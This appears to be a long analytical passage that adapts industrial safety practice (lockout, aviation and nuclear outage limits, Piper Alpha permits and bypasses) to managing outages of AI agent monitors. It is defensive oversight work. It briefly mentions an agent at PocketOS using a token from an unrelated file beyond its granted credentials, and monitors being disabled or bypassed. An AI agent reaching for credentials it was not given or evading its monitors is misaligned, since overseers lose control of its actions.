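*Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2007) found no evidence that the rule caused the fall in deaths. In construction, which the rule does not cover, the rate of machinery deaths fell almost as fast over the same years, by 4.53% a year. After allowing for changes in the economy and the workforce, the study estimated that the rule was associated with an increase of 0.05 deaths per 100,000 workers, or about seven deaths a year. The 95% interval ran from a decrease of 0.14 to an increase of 0.25, so the result is consistent with no effect.

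The study could have missed a modest benefit. Death records do not identify lockout failures, so Bulzacchelli and colleagues had to count all machinery deaths. Lockout failures cause an estimated 43% to 76% of these. OSHA had predicted 64 to 113 fewer deaths a year, and the researchers estimated that they had a 50% to 80% chance of detecting a benefit that large. The interval is more informative. Its largest decrease, 0.14, corresponds to about 20 deaths if 0.05 corresponds to seven. Some of their alternative models allow for a decrease of about 40 deaths, still well below OSHA's prediction.

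OSHA's own review was more favourable, crediting the rule with cutting deaths from unexpected machine starts by 20% to 55% in the car and steel industries, according to Relias Media's *Lockout/tagout standard successful in saving lives*. However, Bulzacchelli and colleagues point out that the car industry's data began only after the rule and the steel industry's data gave lockout deaths only as a share of all deaths. Neither dataset can show that the rule reduced the death rate.

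A rule can fail even if the procedure works, because people may not follow it. Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues read summaries of 592 fatal incidents from 1984 to 1997 for *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (2008). In 58.8% of the incidents nobody had attempted lockout, and in another 9.3% probably nobody had. In 5.2%, an attempted lockout failed because of human error. Only seven incidents (1.2%) resulted from a mechanical failure even though people had used the procedures. The summaries of the rest did not make clear what had happened.

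In one case a supervisor started a mixer from a remote panel without knowing that a worker was inside cleaning it. A personal lock on the mixer's power supply would have prevented that.

The seven incidents cannot prove that lockout almost never fails, though they may suggest it. The researchers found their cases by searching for the keyword "lockout", so the sample consists of failures to control energy. To measure how well lockout protects people, they would also need to know how many jobs workers completed safely with and without it. The comparison over time is more informative, because nobody had attempted lockout in 59.6% of the incidents before 1990 and 57.2% of those after. The law therefore seems to have changed little about how these deaths happened.

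In *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program*, Parker, Yamin and colleagues (2015) found that small metalworking firms had lockable switches for 88% of the items checked, but scored an average of only 8% for written procedures at the machines. In the 160 firms that completed a year of visits from insurers' safety consultants, the average score for procedures rose to 33%. The study had no comparison group, and the consultants scored equipment and documents, not whether workers locked the machines. Still, a lack of hardware was evidently not the main obstacle to locking them.

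Lockout was the fourth most cited OSHA standard in the 2025 fiscal year, with 2,562 violations, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final ‘Top 10’ data for FY 2025*. Faults with written procedures were the most common violations in the preliminary breakdown in Safety+Health's *OSHA’s Top 10*. The citations show that violations persist 35 years after the rule took effect, but they do not measure how many firms comply, because they depend on where inspectors go.

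### Lockout for an AI agent

Each step has a plausible counterpart when engineers have to repair a failed AI monitor. Companies have some experience of pausing agents, as Anthropic did with its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. The full sequence below is proposed by analogy with factories and has not been tested.

| Factory step | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Prepare | List the agents that rely on the monitor, what they can access and what they are doing. Warn their users |
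| Shut down | Pause each agent at a point where its work is consistent |
| Isolate | Withdraw the credentials that let it act on other systems |
| Lock | Let only the people repairing the monitor restore access |
| Release stored energy | Hold or cancel queued and scheduled jobs, and stop helper agents |
| Verify | Try a harmless action with the old credentials, and check that nothing is still running |

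An orderly shutdown matters because an agent may be halfway through a change. If it has copied half of a customer database to a new server and redirected some users there, an immediate stop could leave both copies incomplete. The new robot standard similarly requires a normal stop as well as an emergency stop, partly so that people do not use the emergency stop for everyday purposes.

Telling an agent to stop is like pressing a machine's stop button, because it works only if the agent and its software respond as intended. Withdrawing the agent's credentials is more like opening a circuit breaker, because other systems then reject its commands. But engineers have to withdraw every credential the agent could use. The agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file, so cancelling only the credentials it had been given would not have stopped it.

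Jobs that an agent has already queued can still run after it is paused, much as stored energy can still move a machine after it is shut off. Suppose that at 2 p.m. an agent schedules a script to delete old files at midnight, and the monitor fails at 3 p.m. Pausing the agent would not stop the script. Engineers could cancel the script, or hold it for review to avoid losing legitimate work. Other programs may keep adding jobs to the queue, so engineers would have to recheck the queue during the repair, as workers recheck a machine in which air pressure can build up again.

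The last step is easy to omit because a paused agent looks inactive, but a helper agent may still be running under another name while the dashboard shows no activity. Engineers can test the isolation by trying a harmless command, such as creating an empty file. As with the machine, they should first make sure that the test can do no damage if the command runs.

The people repairing a monitor may need a running agent to test it. They could adapt the factory sequence for tests under power by giving the agent a separate account with dummy data, running the test, and withdrawing access again until the repair is complete.

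### Restricting an agent instead of stopping it

For an AI system, the equivalent of running a machine at reduced speed is read-only access or a shorter list of permitted actions. Claude Code's error guide similarly advises users to continue with read-only tasks during a monitor outage.

A robot at reduced speed can still make all its usual movements, whereas a read-only agent works at full speed but can't change anything. Read-only access prevents deletions but not leaks, because an agent that can read confidential files and contact outside websites could still send the contents away. A safe restricted mode would therefore also have to limit outgoing connections.

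Engineers could also limit the system's speed directly. At 100 actions an hour, one person has 36 seconds to look at each. That may be enough to recognise a file being renamed but not to judge a long script, so a speed limit works best when the system is restricted to a short list of simple actions.

An enabling switch for agents might be a permission that expires after five minutes unless the supervisor renews it. If the supervisor became distracted or left, the agent would stop. With a robot's enabling switch, both instinctive reactions to a frightening movement stop the robot. An ordinary approval prompt offers less protection because a tired user habitually clicks "approve", which lets the agent continue. A renewable permission would have the same weakness if people learned to renew it without looking. Experiments could test whether they would.

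Remote diagnosis is easier with software than with robots. Engineers can often study a failed monitor using copies of its records, without involving a live agent.

### Failing closed or failing open

Some recent proposals for AI agents favour failing closed or restricting the agent. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for judging whether companies' agents are ready for use, recommends that an agent stop, do less or refer the matter to a person when its authority is missing or its instructions conflict. For example, an agent could prepare a $75,000 payment but not send it until the right person had approved it. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should give agents more autonomy only after choosing a measurable warning signal, a response to it and a person responsible for dealing with it. Both papers make arguments about design and do not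 test how agents or staff behave when a monitor fails.

The case for failing open is that stopping can also do harm. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's waiting cars held up emergency crews. A hospital that paused its bed-assignment agent without enough staff to take over might have to keep patients waiting in ambulances.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. In the previous section's invented example, agents attempt 0.1 harmful actions an hour and people standing in for the monitor block 30% of them, so 0.07 an hour get through. Suppose each action that gets through costs $50,000, a complete stop costs $5,000 an hour in lost service, and a restricted mode prevents 90% of the harm but provides only half the service.

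| Choice during the outage | Expected harm per hour | Lost service per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with people checking | $3,500 | $0 | $3,500 |
| Restrict the agents | $350 | $2,500 | $2,850 |
| Stop the agents | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

In this example, restricting the system is cheapest. Stopping it would be cheapest if a stop cost only $500 an hour, and carrying on would be cheapest if a stop cost $10,000 an hour. But a company seldom knows how many of its agents' actions are harmful, and an average is a poor guide if one action could be catastrophic. The company also bears most of the cost of stopping, while customers or strangers may bear much of the harm from carrying on. It therefore has a reason to keep the system running without its safeguard more often than it should.

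The lockout rule contains a useful model for services that cannot stop, because it makes stopping the default and requires the employer to justify carrying on. OSHA exempts hot tapping, in which workers weld a new connection onto a pressurised pipeline while gas, water or oil is still in it, if the employer shows that continuous service is essential and a shutdown is impractical. The employer must also follow documented procedures and use special equipment that provides "proven effective protection."

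A company could apply the same test to its agents before any monitor fails. Many companies could probably show that a few of their services are essential, but proven protection would be harder to show because there is little evidence of how well people check agents' work without a monitor. It also makes sense to decide separately for each kind of action. During an outage, the hospital could let its agent keep suggesting beds to a nurse but not discharge patients from the system.

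Holding back a new model while repairing a broken evaluator may do little harm, because users usually still have the old model, though the delay can be costly for the developer. The developer could instead restrict the release to a small group at first, but this would not help if the evaluator was meant to detect a danger that arises when the developer itself uses the model.

Users also have to be able to tolerate a system that fails closed, meaning that agents halt whenever the monitor stops responding. If the monitor drops out for a minute twenty times a day, users lose twenty minutes of work and have a reason to switch it off, as operators did with safety devices in Swedish factories. A second monitor that takes over automatically would reduce the number of stops, and a read-only mode would let some work continue during the remaining ones.

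The record of lockout is a reason not to rely on telling staff to pause their agents. Lockout requires a worker to walk to a switch and fit a lock while production is held up, and apparently nobody did this in most of the fatal incidents that Bulzacchelli and colleagues reviewed. Software can block an unchecked action without anyone having to remember the rule, provided that the block does not depend on the monitor that has failed.

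## How long may a system run with a failed safeguard?

Airlines and nuclear plants may keep operating with some equipment out of service, but only within time limits set in advance. The limits range from a few hours for some reactor equipment to about four months for some aircraft parts. A company that cannot pause its AI agents while it repairs a monitor could set similar limits, though it would have much less data to base them on.

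### Broken parts on an aircraft

A *minimum equipment list* specifies which items on an airline's aircraft may be broken, for how long and under what conditions. According to Aero Corner's *The MEL*, the manufacturer and the FAA jointly develop a master list for each type of aircraft. An airline's list may be stricter than the master list but not more lenient. An aircraft that does not meet the list's terms stays on the ground until mechanics repair it. Because the list already exists when a part breaks, staff at the gate do not have to weigh the danger against a delayed flight.

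Each item belongs to a repair category. A glossary by the aviation vendor Aviatize gives these deadlines, which exclude the day of discovery for categories B, C and D:

| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | Stated separately for each item |
| B | 3 calendar days |
| C | 10 calendar days |
| D | 120 calendar days |

If a mechanic finds a category B fault on a Monday, the airline has until the end of Thursday to repair it, however much the aircraft flies. A category A limit in the list may instead be set in flights or flight time. The count then begins with the next flight, as Bentley (2017) explains for an aviation training firm. Airlines may extend a category B or C deadline once, under approved procedures, according to the trade site AviationSouk.

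The conditions for operating with a failed safeguard can matter more than the repair deadline. For example, a minimum equipment list may allow a flight with faulty ice protection only if the aircraft stays out of icing conditions. The crew then avoids the hazard the equipment protects against, so it matters less how long the repair takes.

Somebody must also have studied whether the aircraft can fly safely without the item. An FAA notice (2022) uses the term "unevaluated relief item" for equipment that an airline wants to add to its list but that nobody assessed for this purpose when the FAA approved the design. A company that has never examined what its agents could do without their monitor similarly has no basis for choosing even a short time limit.

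These lists apply to faults that people find before departure. A deadline in days would not have helped the crew of Air France 447, who lost their speed readings in flight.

### Allowed outage times at nuclear plants

The operating licence of an American nuclear plant includes *technical specifications*, which set the conditions under which the plant may run. If a required piece of safety equipment is out of service, an *allowed outage time* (called a "completion time" in newer documents) limits how long the plant may keep running without it. These limits usually range from 8 hours to 14 days, and a plant that exceeds one normally has to shut down.

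Plants can ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change a limit, for instance because a repair tends to take longer than the limit allows. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), known as Regulatory Guide 1.177, describes a voluntary method for justifying such a change. Its main calculation is:

added risk = (damage frequency with equipment out − baseline frequency) × duration

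"Damage" here means damage to the reactor core. Both frequencies come from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how combinations of failures could lead to that damage. The baseline includes the usual equipment outages for repair and maintenance.

In an invented example, a plant's baseline rate is one core damage event in 100,000 years, and losing a certain pump raises it to six, an increase of five. If the pump is out for seven days, or about 0.019 of a year, the added probability of core damage is 0.96 in a million. After 14 days it is 1.9 in a million.

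The 2011 guide treats an added probability of core damage as small if it is below one in a million for a single outage, so it would support a seven-day limit for this pump but not a 14-day one. The threshold for a large, early release of radioactive material is one in ten million. If a plant needs extra time only once, the guide accepts an added probability of core damage of up to one in 100,000, provided that effective measures reduce the added risk. The NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, shows that a newer revision replaced this one in January 2021, so these values may have changed.

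The NRC described the values as approximate and did not want decisions based on the calculation alone. *Risk-Informed Methodology for decision-making on Technical Specifications Allowed Outage Times* (Authén and Cederhorn, 2024) also combines calculations of this kind with a qualitative risk analysis.

A limit on each outage does not limit the total risk, because technical specifications do not usually restrict how often a plant may use its allowance. In the invented example, ten seven-day outages a year would nearly double the plant's baseline risk. The guide therefore also covers how a permanent change would affect the plant's average risk over a year. At Buncefield, even a three-day limit on running with the sticking tank gauge might never have expired, because each quick fix would have restarted the count.

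Two outages at once can be far more dangerous than either alone. The guide calls for plants to identify dangerous combinations in advance and to reassess the risk when more equipment fails. For example, a plant might test the backup pump before starting planned work on the main one. With the NRC's approval, plants can also extend some limits by calculating them based on which equipment is out at the time.

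The reason for an outage matters too. Suppose each of two identical pumps fails 1% of the times it is needed, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that would disable both pumps, such as a badly made part used in each. If one pump is out for planned maintenance, the other has a 1% chance of failing. But if the first pump broke down, the other has about a 10% chance of failing, because whatever broke the first may also have broken the second.

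Reactor fuel continues to produce heat after shutdown. If the broken equipment helps to remove that heat, keeping the plant running during the repair may be safer than shutting it down. Plant operators can compare the two risks to support a longer time limit for the repair. If both risks are too high, the guide advises looking for ways to reduce them rather than just allowing more time.

### A worked example for an AI monitor

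The formula given earlier for a monitor outage has the same form as the nuclear one, with missed harmful actions in place of core damage. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are seriously harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones, so it misses 0.5 a day. Then the monitor fails, and people review a random 2% of the actions instead. They catch 80% of the harmful actions they see, which is only 1.6% of all the harmful actions, so they miss 9.84 a day.

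A six-hour outage is a quarter of a day, so the added harm is:

(9.84 − 0.5) × 0.25 ≈ 2.3 missed harmful actions

In total, 2.46 harmful actions get through in those six hours, compared with 0.125 in six hours with the monitor working. If this is the month's only outage, it takes up 0.8% of the month's 720 hours but accounts for about 14% of the harmful actions that get through.

The company has several options for those six hours.

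| Choice for six hours | Actions taken | Share reviewed by people | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor working normally | 250,000 | None | 0.125 |
| Monitor out, agents at full volume | 250,000 | 2% | 2.46 |
| Monitor out, agents at a tenth of the volume | 25,000 | 20% | 0.21 |
| Monitor out, agents paused | 0 | None | 0 |

If the agents are slowed to a tenth as many actions, missed harm falls by more than 90%, because they take fewer harmful actions and the same number of reviews covers ten times as large a share of what they do. At about 66,000 actions a day, the reviewers would miss no more harm than the monitor normally misses at full volume, so by this measure the company would not need a time limit.

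The reviewers' skill hardly matters at full volume, because they never see 98% of the actions. If they were tired and caught only 40% of the harmful actions they saw, the number missed in six hours would rise from 2.46 to 2.48. If they could choose which actions to read, and half of all the harmful actions were among the 2% they chose, they would miss 1.5 at their usual catch rate.

Even the 2% amounts to 5,000 reviews in six hours. At one minute each, the company would need 14 people working without a break.

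Pausing the agents also prevents less harm than the zero in the table suggests. If the agents do the postponed work later, with the monitor running, the expected number of missed harmful actions will still be the normal 0.125.

To turn these figures into a time limit, the company must decide how much added harm it will accept per outage. If it chooses 0.5 missed harmful actions, the agents may run at full volume for about 77 minutes, or at a tenth of the volume for about 35 hours. But 0.5 is arbitrary. The NRC chose its value to match the nuclear industry's existing maintenance limits, whereas AI companies have no agreed figure for a monitor outage.

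### How far to trust such a calculation

The figure of 10 harmful actions a day is the weakest in the example, because companies have published little that would let anyone estimate it for their agents. If the true figure were 100, a six-hour outage would let through 24.6 harmful actions, and the 77-minute limit would fall to less than eight minutes.

The outage's 14% share of the month's missed harm does not depend on the agents' harm rate, because that rate affects normal running and the outage equally. The share is the same whether there are 10 harmful actions a day or 100. Similarly, the NRC reports that errors in a nuclear plant's risk model tend to affect the estimates with and without the equipment in the same way. A company can therefore be fairly confident that slowing the agents is much safer than running them at full volume, even if it cannot say how many harmful actions either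 choice would let through.

The 14% depends on how good the monitor is. The same outage would account for 45% of the month's missed harm if the monitor caught 99% of harmful actions, but only 4% if it caught 80%. As with fences around machines, a high share of harm during outages may be a sign that the safeguard works well the rest of the time.

Another weak assumption is that the agents are no more dangerous during an outage than at other times. This would be badly wrong if an attacker had disabled the monitor to misuse the agents. Faults can also share a cause, as with the two pumps. If the monitor fails because its provider's computers are overloaded, a backup from the same provider may fail at the same time. A software update that damages the monitor may also change the agents' behaviour.

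Harmful actions may also come in clusters. An average of 2.46 per outage could mean two or three in most outages, or none in 99 outages and 246 in the hundredth, when an agent repeats the same mistake across hundreds of customer accounts. In the second case, a company might see dozens of harmless outages and wrongly conclude that its reviewers were coping.

Counting harmful actions also treats them as equally bad. Suppose that one in 1,000 of them causes $1 billion of damage and the rest cause $10,000 each. The 2.3 extra actions that get through in six hours would cause about $23,000 in ordinary damage, but the small chance of a disaster would add an expected $2.3 million. Almost all the expected damage would come from a type of event the company had probably never seen. The nuclear calculation partly avoids this problem because it counts only core damage and large releases. An AI company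 could set a separate, much stricter limit for potentially catastrophic actions, or block them whenever the monitor is out.

The time limit also starts too late if nobody notices the failure. Nuclear plants look for hidden failures by testing standby equipment at fixed intervals, and the NRC's guide applies the same kind of risk analysis to the length of those intervals. If engineers tested the monitor in the example once a day by feeding it a known harmful action, a silent failure would go unnoticed for 12 hours on average. With nobody reviewing in the meantime, about 4.8 extra harmful actions would get through, twice as many as in the six-hour outage. Hourly tests would reduce this to about 0.2. Frequent testing at a nuclear plant can wear out equipment or disturb the reactor, but sending a test message to a monitor should usually have few drawbacks.

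Given these uncertainties, categories like aviation's would probably suit AI companies better at first than a precise limit for each monitor. An agent that only drafts text for people to check might run for days without its monitor, while one that can move money or delete data might have a few minutes or none. The calculation would still help companies compare the options within a category. Aviation's shortest standard deadline, three days, would be far too long for the agents in the example at full volume, because 28 extra harmful actions would get through.

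A deadline can also do harm by rushing the repair. Suppose engineers finish six hours sooner by skipping some checks, which prevents 2.3 missed harmful actions. If their hurried work leaves the monitor catching 80% of harmful actions instead of 95%, it will miss an extra 1.5 a day, or 45 if nobody notices for 30 days. Rushing would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of such a fault by more than about five percentage points.

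Longer deadlines also have a drawback. When a plant requests more time, the NRC's guide suggests assuming that the average unplanned repair will take proportionally longer. An AI company could avoid much of this dilemma by applying the deadline to the agents instead of the engineers. When time ran out, software would automatically slow or pause the agents, and the engineers could take as long as they needed to repair the monitor properly.

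## Who may switch off a safeguard, and how is it put back?

A repair deadline limits how long a safeguard may be out of service, but it does not determine who may disable it, who else must know, or what must happen before people rely on it again. Process plants handle these matters largely through work permits, written shift handovers, lists of disabled safeguards and a final test. The Piper Alpha oil platform also had permits and handovers, and their failure led to the deaths of 167 people.

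### Piper Alpha

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had two pumps for injecting condensate, a liquid that was mostly propane, into the pipeline that carried its oil ashore. One pump ran while the other stood by. With neither pump working, the platform and two of its neighbours would have had to shut down, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*.

On 6 July 1988, pump A was out of service for maintenance. Workers had also removed its pressure relief valve for testing, and had almost certainly closed the open pipe with a metal plate called a blind flange. They had not tightened the flange fully or tested it for leaks. The valve belonged one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away, so nobody at the pump could see that it was missing. When the valve was ready to go back, no lifting equipment was available, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018). The supervisor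 suspended the job until the next day.

At about 9:45 p.m. pump B stopped, and the operators could not restart it. They knew that pump A was awaiting maintenance but that work on the pump itself had not begun, so bringing it back into service seemed reasonable, but they did not know about the valve. Condensate leaked from the flange, perhaps as little as 30 kilograms in 30 seconds, and exploded at about 10 p.m. An oil fire followed, and over the next 80 minutes the gas pipelines connecting the platform to others ruptured one after another. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two rescuers.

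*Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) takes this sequence from the Scottish judge Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which considered it the most likely. Most of the physical evidence was on the seabed, and none of the platform's senior managers had survived. If the inquiry was right, the operators released the hazard by correcting an ordinary disturbance.

### The permit and the handover

A *permit to work* is a signed document that authorises one job on one piece of equipment for a limited time. It names the hazards and describes how workers have made the equipment safe. The people who run the plant issue it, and the people who do the work sign for it. Permits on a platform came from a central point so that jobs would not conflict (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

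Two permits covered the work on pump A, one for the pump and one for the valve, with no cross-reference between them. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, filed by trade and not by location, so an operator checking on the pump could have looked under the wrong trade and missed the valve permit. A list in the control room, arranged by equipment, would have shown both jobs together.

A *written handover* gives the incoming shift a list of everything that is out of service or unfinished. On Piper Alpha, the outgoing shift mentioned the work on the pump but not the removal of the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log recorded it. Under the company's procedure, maintenance and operations staff had to inspect the site and sign off permits together. But the operators were busy with their own handover at shift change, so maintenance staff got used to signing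 alone and leaving the permit behind.

The platform also had no physical safeguard in case the paperwork failed. To restart pump A, the operators only had to restore its electricity, reconnect the air supply to its valves and press some buttons. A lock fitted by the people working on the relief valve would have stopped them.

None of this was unusual for the platform. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the inquiry report, describes permits with missing signatures and missing gas test results. Operations staff often closed permits without visiting the site. The lead safety operator monitored the permit system and reported no problems, and managers took the lack of bad news to mean that all was well.

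They had been warned ten months earlier, when a rigger died on the platform after the night shift improvised a lifting job without an additional permit and without enough information from the day shift. In a 2018 speech, Cullen said that the company did not examine the quality of the handover when it investigated the death, and that the resulting changes had no lasting effect. He repeated his original verdict that the permit system was "being operated routinely in a casual and unsafe manner."

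Piper Alpha is strong evidence that a permit can become a form that people sign without looking at the equipment. The inquiry found that the procedure was inadequate, that staff did not follow it or have enough training, and that nobody monitored it. The disaster is therefore poor evidence of how much permits help when people use them properly, and a single case cannot show how often permits deteriorate in this way. The studies of lockout deaths come closest to providing broader figures, but they also found that people usually had not attempted the procedure.

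### Permits for an AI monitor

When a monitor blocks a team's agents, that team has the strongest reason to switch the monitor off. A company could therefore require a permit approved by someone outside the team who does not share its deadline. The permit would list the monitor, the agents that depend on it, what those agents can still do, and who is checking their work while the monitor is off.

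The approver would also need to see other open work on the same agents. Suppose one team switches a monitor off for two hours to update it. Meanwhile, another team gives the agents permission to change customer records, assuming the monitor will catch mistakes. Each change might be safe alone. Listing permits by agent would reveal the conflict, but filing them by team would repeat Piper Alpha's mistake of filing them by trade.

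Approval from outside can also become routine. Someone who grants forty requests a week and refuses none may have stopped reading them. One check would be to compare a few closed permits each month with the system's records, to find out whether the agents were restricted as recorded on the permit. Managers on Piper Alpha made no independent check of this kind.

Repairs to an evaluator need similar independence. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, which suggests that, at a minimum, a company should not rely solely on the evaluated model to repair its own evaluation. A person or a different model could review the changes.

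A second model is not fully independent, however. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, warns that an AI grader may make the same errors as the system it grades, or agree with it too readily. Staff could also rerun the repaired test on an older model whose score they know. If that model scored 40% before the repair and 25% afterwards, the repair has changed the test, and staff should find out how before using the new result.

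Long repairs would also need a handover. An engineer in London passing the work to a colleague in San Francisco would list the paused agents, the withdrawn credentials and the scheduled jobs on hold. Reid and colleagues propose a similar fixed format for tasks that agents pass to one another. It would state the objective, sender, receiver and relevant context, so that a human reviewer could follow the work without reading every message.

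### Bypasses that expire

Piper Alpha's fire pumps could start automatically, but a pump starting up could injure a diver within about five metres of its inlet. Staff therefore switched the pumps to manual when divers were in the sea. Other platforms did this only while divers were working close to the inlets. Divers were in the water so often at Piper Alpha that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. A 1983 audit had recommended ending the practice.

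On the night of the fire, smoke and flames kept everyone from reaching the pumps. Water might not have saved the platform, because tests two months earlier had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in one of the worst-affected areas. But Macleod and Richardson think water might have cooled the gas pipelines enough to prevent or delay their rupture.

Switching the pumps to manual was a bypass made for a good reason but with no set end. A *bypass register* lists each disabled safeguard with the reason, who approved it, who must restore it, the interim protection and when the bypass expires. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, similarly requires plants to authorise and record bypasses, limit their duration and provide other protection while they last.

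Naming an owner matters because a task may be left undone if nobody in particular is responsible for it. Cullen gives the example of the 1987 fire at King's Cross station in London. After earlier fires, staff had proposed cleaning the escalators' running tracks better and replacing wood with metal, but nobody was responsible for the proposals and they got lost. An expiry date addresses the risk that people get used to a missing safeguard. According to Cullen, safety equipment at the Thorp nuclear reprocessing plant had been out of order for so long that staff regarded this as normal.

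Software can enforce an expiry better than a paper register can. An engineer might disable a monitor for two hours, and it would then switch back on unless a second person renewed the setting and gave a reason. If the monitor was still broken by then, the agents would pause or lose their riskier permissions. With a weekly expiry, the setting that switched off Anthropic's biological weapons filters for eleven months would have needed nearly fifty renewals, and somebody would probably have questioned one of them.

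That works only if the company recognises the setting as a bypass, and here nobody had noticed that it disabled the filters on the contractor platforms. A register that depends on people to report bypasses will miss the ones they make by accident. A program could find these by checking every day whether each system is running the safeguards it should.

### Proving that the safeguard works

A *return-to-service test* is most useful if someone other than the repairer runs it and checks the whole chain from hazard to response. The tester must also confirm that the test itself has not left the safeguard disabled, as a test could at Buncefield.

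People can still explain away a bad result. Cullen describes how this happened in 2010 on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, before the blowout at the Macondo well. Engineers had declared the cement plug in the well a success and did not evaluate it further, because they assumed that a pressure test would show whether the well was sealed. But the drillers treated that test as a formality that would confirm the engineers' success. After the third attempt, the pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero, a clear failure. The drillers kept testing and suggesting explanations until they had persuaded themselves that the well was sealed.

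Testers can reduce this danger by writing down what counts as a pass before they begin. For an AI monitor, they could use known-bad cases, meaning recorded or invented actions that the monitor should flag. The number of cases matters. Suppose a properly working monitor catches 95% of such actions and a badly repaired one catches 80%, with each result independent of the others.

| Test | Chance that the healthy monitor passes | Chance that the badly repaired monitor passes |
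|---|---|---|
| 20 cases, at most 2 misses | 92% | 21% |
| 100 cases, at most 11 misses | 99.6% | 1.3% |

If repaired monitors were tested on 20 cases, about one in five of the badly repaired ones would go back into service. A hundred cases distinguish good repairs from bad ones well, but only if the cases are varied, because a hundred versions of the same deletion command would reveal little more than one.

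The test also needs harmless cases, because a monitor that flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Testers should replace some cases each time, or the engineers may tune the monitor to those examples. A few cases should follow the same path as the agents' real commands, since a monitor can pass every test on an engineer's computer even if live traffic bypasses it. Once the monitor is back in service, staff can keep sending it occasional test cases, which Shelby calls "canary sets".

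Finally, staff should run the restored monitor on the agents' records from the outage and undo what damage they can. They need to test the monitor first, because a faulty one could wrongly clear the whole period. The search should start from the monitor's last successful test, not from when someone noticed the fault. If the monitor passed a test at 9 a.m. on Monday and an engineer found it broken at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, staff have 54 hours of records to check.

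### Testing the people who stand in

While the monitor is out of service, human reviewers replace it, and the company may never have measured their performance. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The company would track how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they overrule an agent. If the load exceeded the limit, the company would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Automated rules could decide low-risk, reversible actions and leave irreversible or unfamiliar ones to people.

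Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether the limit is right with seeded errors, including replays of near misses. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar planted errors. Reviewers would first judge comparable cases with plenty of time. If they caught 18 out of 20 errors that way but only 11 out of 20 under the normal load, they probably know enough but have too much to do.

A handful of seeded errors would not be enough to judge an individual. Someone who catches six out of ten could have a true catch rate from about 30% to 80%, whereas 120 out of 200 would narrow the range to about 53% to 67%. The software must also keep a seeded action from running even if a reviewer approves it. Reviewers who expect planted errors may pay closer attention than usual, so the results could overstate how many errors they normally catch.

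Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. Reid and colleagues would let them stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse actions that have not yet taken full effect. Waiting for permission can delay a shutdown, as it did on the platforms connected to Piper Alpha. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, managers on those platforms knew that something was wrong but assumed that they would be told if they needed to shut down. The first explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications.

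Oil from the neighbouring Tartan and Claymore platforms therefore kept flowing and fed the fire beneath the gas pipelines. Tartan began to stop production at about 10:40 p.m. and Claymore at about 11 p.m. Macleod and Richardson conclude that shutting the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference. A reviewer who loses contact with the team that runs an agent should similarly be free to pause it without asking permission.

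Drills would test all of this together, and Shelby would have companies treat the discovery of a fallback that exists only on paper as a serious finding. A drill for a monitor outage might work like this:

1. Engineers choose a group of agents, at first ones that work on dummy data, and withhold the monitor's decisions from the people on duty.
2. Those people have to notice the outage, pause or restrict the agents, and review whatever continues. The drill includes seeded errors and a realistic number of requests.
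3. The monitor keeps running in the background, and software still enforces its blocks on the most dangerous actions.
4. Engineers test the monitor, restore it and compare its decisions with the reviewers'.

That comparison would measure the share of harmful actions that people catch when they stand in for a monitor. The calculations in earlier sections had to use an invented figure for this share. Some drills should come without warning, and some at night or when the agents are busiest, because the pilots of Air France 447 had practised only a version of their emergency that involved no surprise. Reid and colleagues also propose breaking parts of a system of agents, for instance by delaying replies or making a helper agent unavailable, to learn whether the fault spreads to the rest of the system.

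The fallback can be software instead of a person. In one of Shelby's invented examples, a bank replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model. If the bank keeps the old rules up to date, it can return to them during an outage, and a drill would show whether they still work.

Drills are easy to neglect. Piper Alpha's rules called for an evacuation drill every week, but the crew held only 13 in one six-month period and no full shutdown drill in the three years before the disaster. Several survivors said they had never learned where the life rafts were or how to launch them.

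These are still only proposals for AI monitors. Reid and colleagues report no trial of their load limits or seeded errors, and Shelby's examples are illustrations rather than tests. A company with a team of reviewers could test seeded errors within weeks, and it would learn more from one disappointing result than from writing another policy.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal rule on human oversight. The rule applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, in the courts, or as safety components of certain products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to detect anomalies, remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, override its output, and stop it "in a safe state".

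The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Commission's *Article 15* lists backup or fail-safe plans as measures that "may" help to make a system robust, but does not require them.

Article 14 does not mention monitor outages or bypasses. It sets no time limit for running a system without a monitor, and requires no bypass register or return-to-service test. A regulator could still argue that it covers outages and bypasses indirectly, because nobody can effectively oversee a system through a monitor that is not running. The article's closest equivalent to the industrial procedures is a requirement that two competent people separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it.

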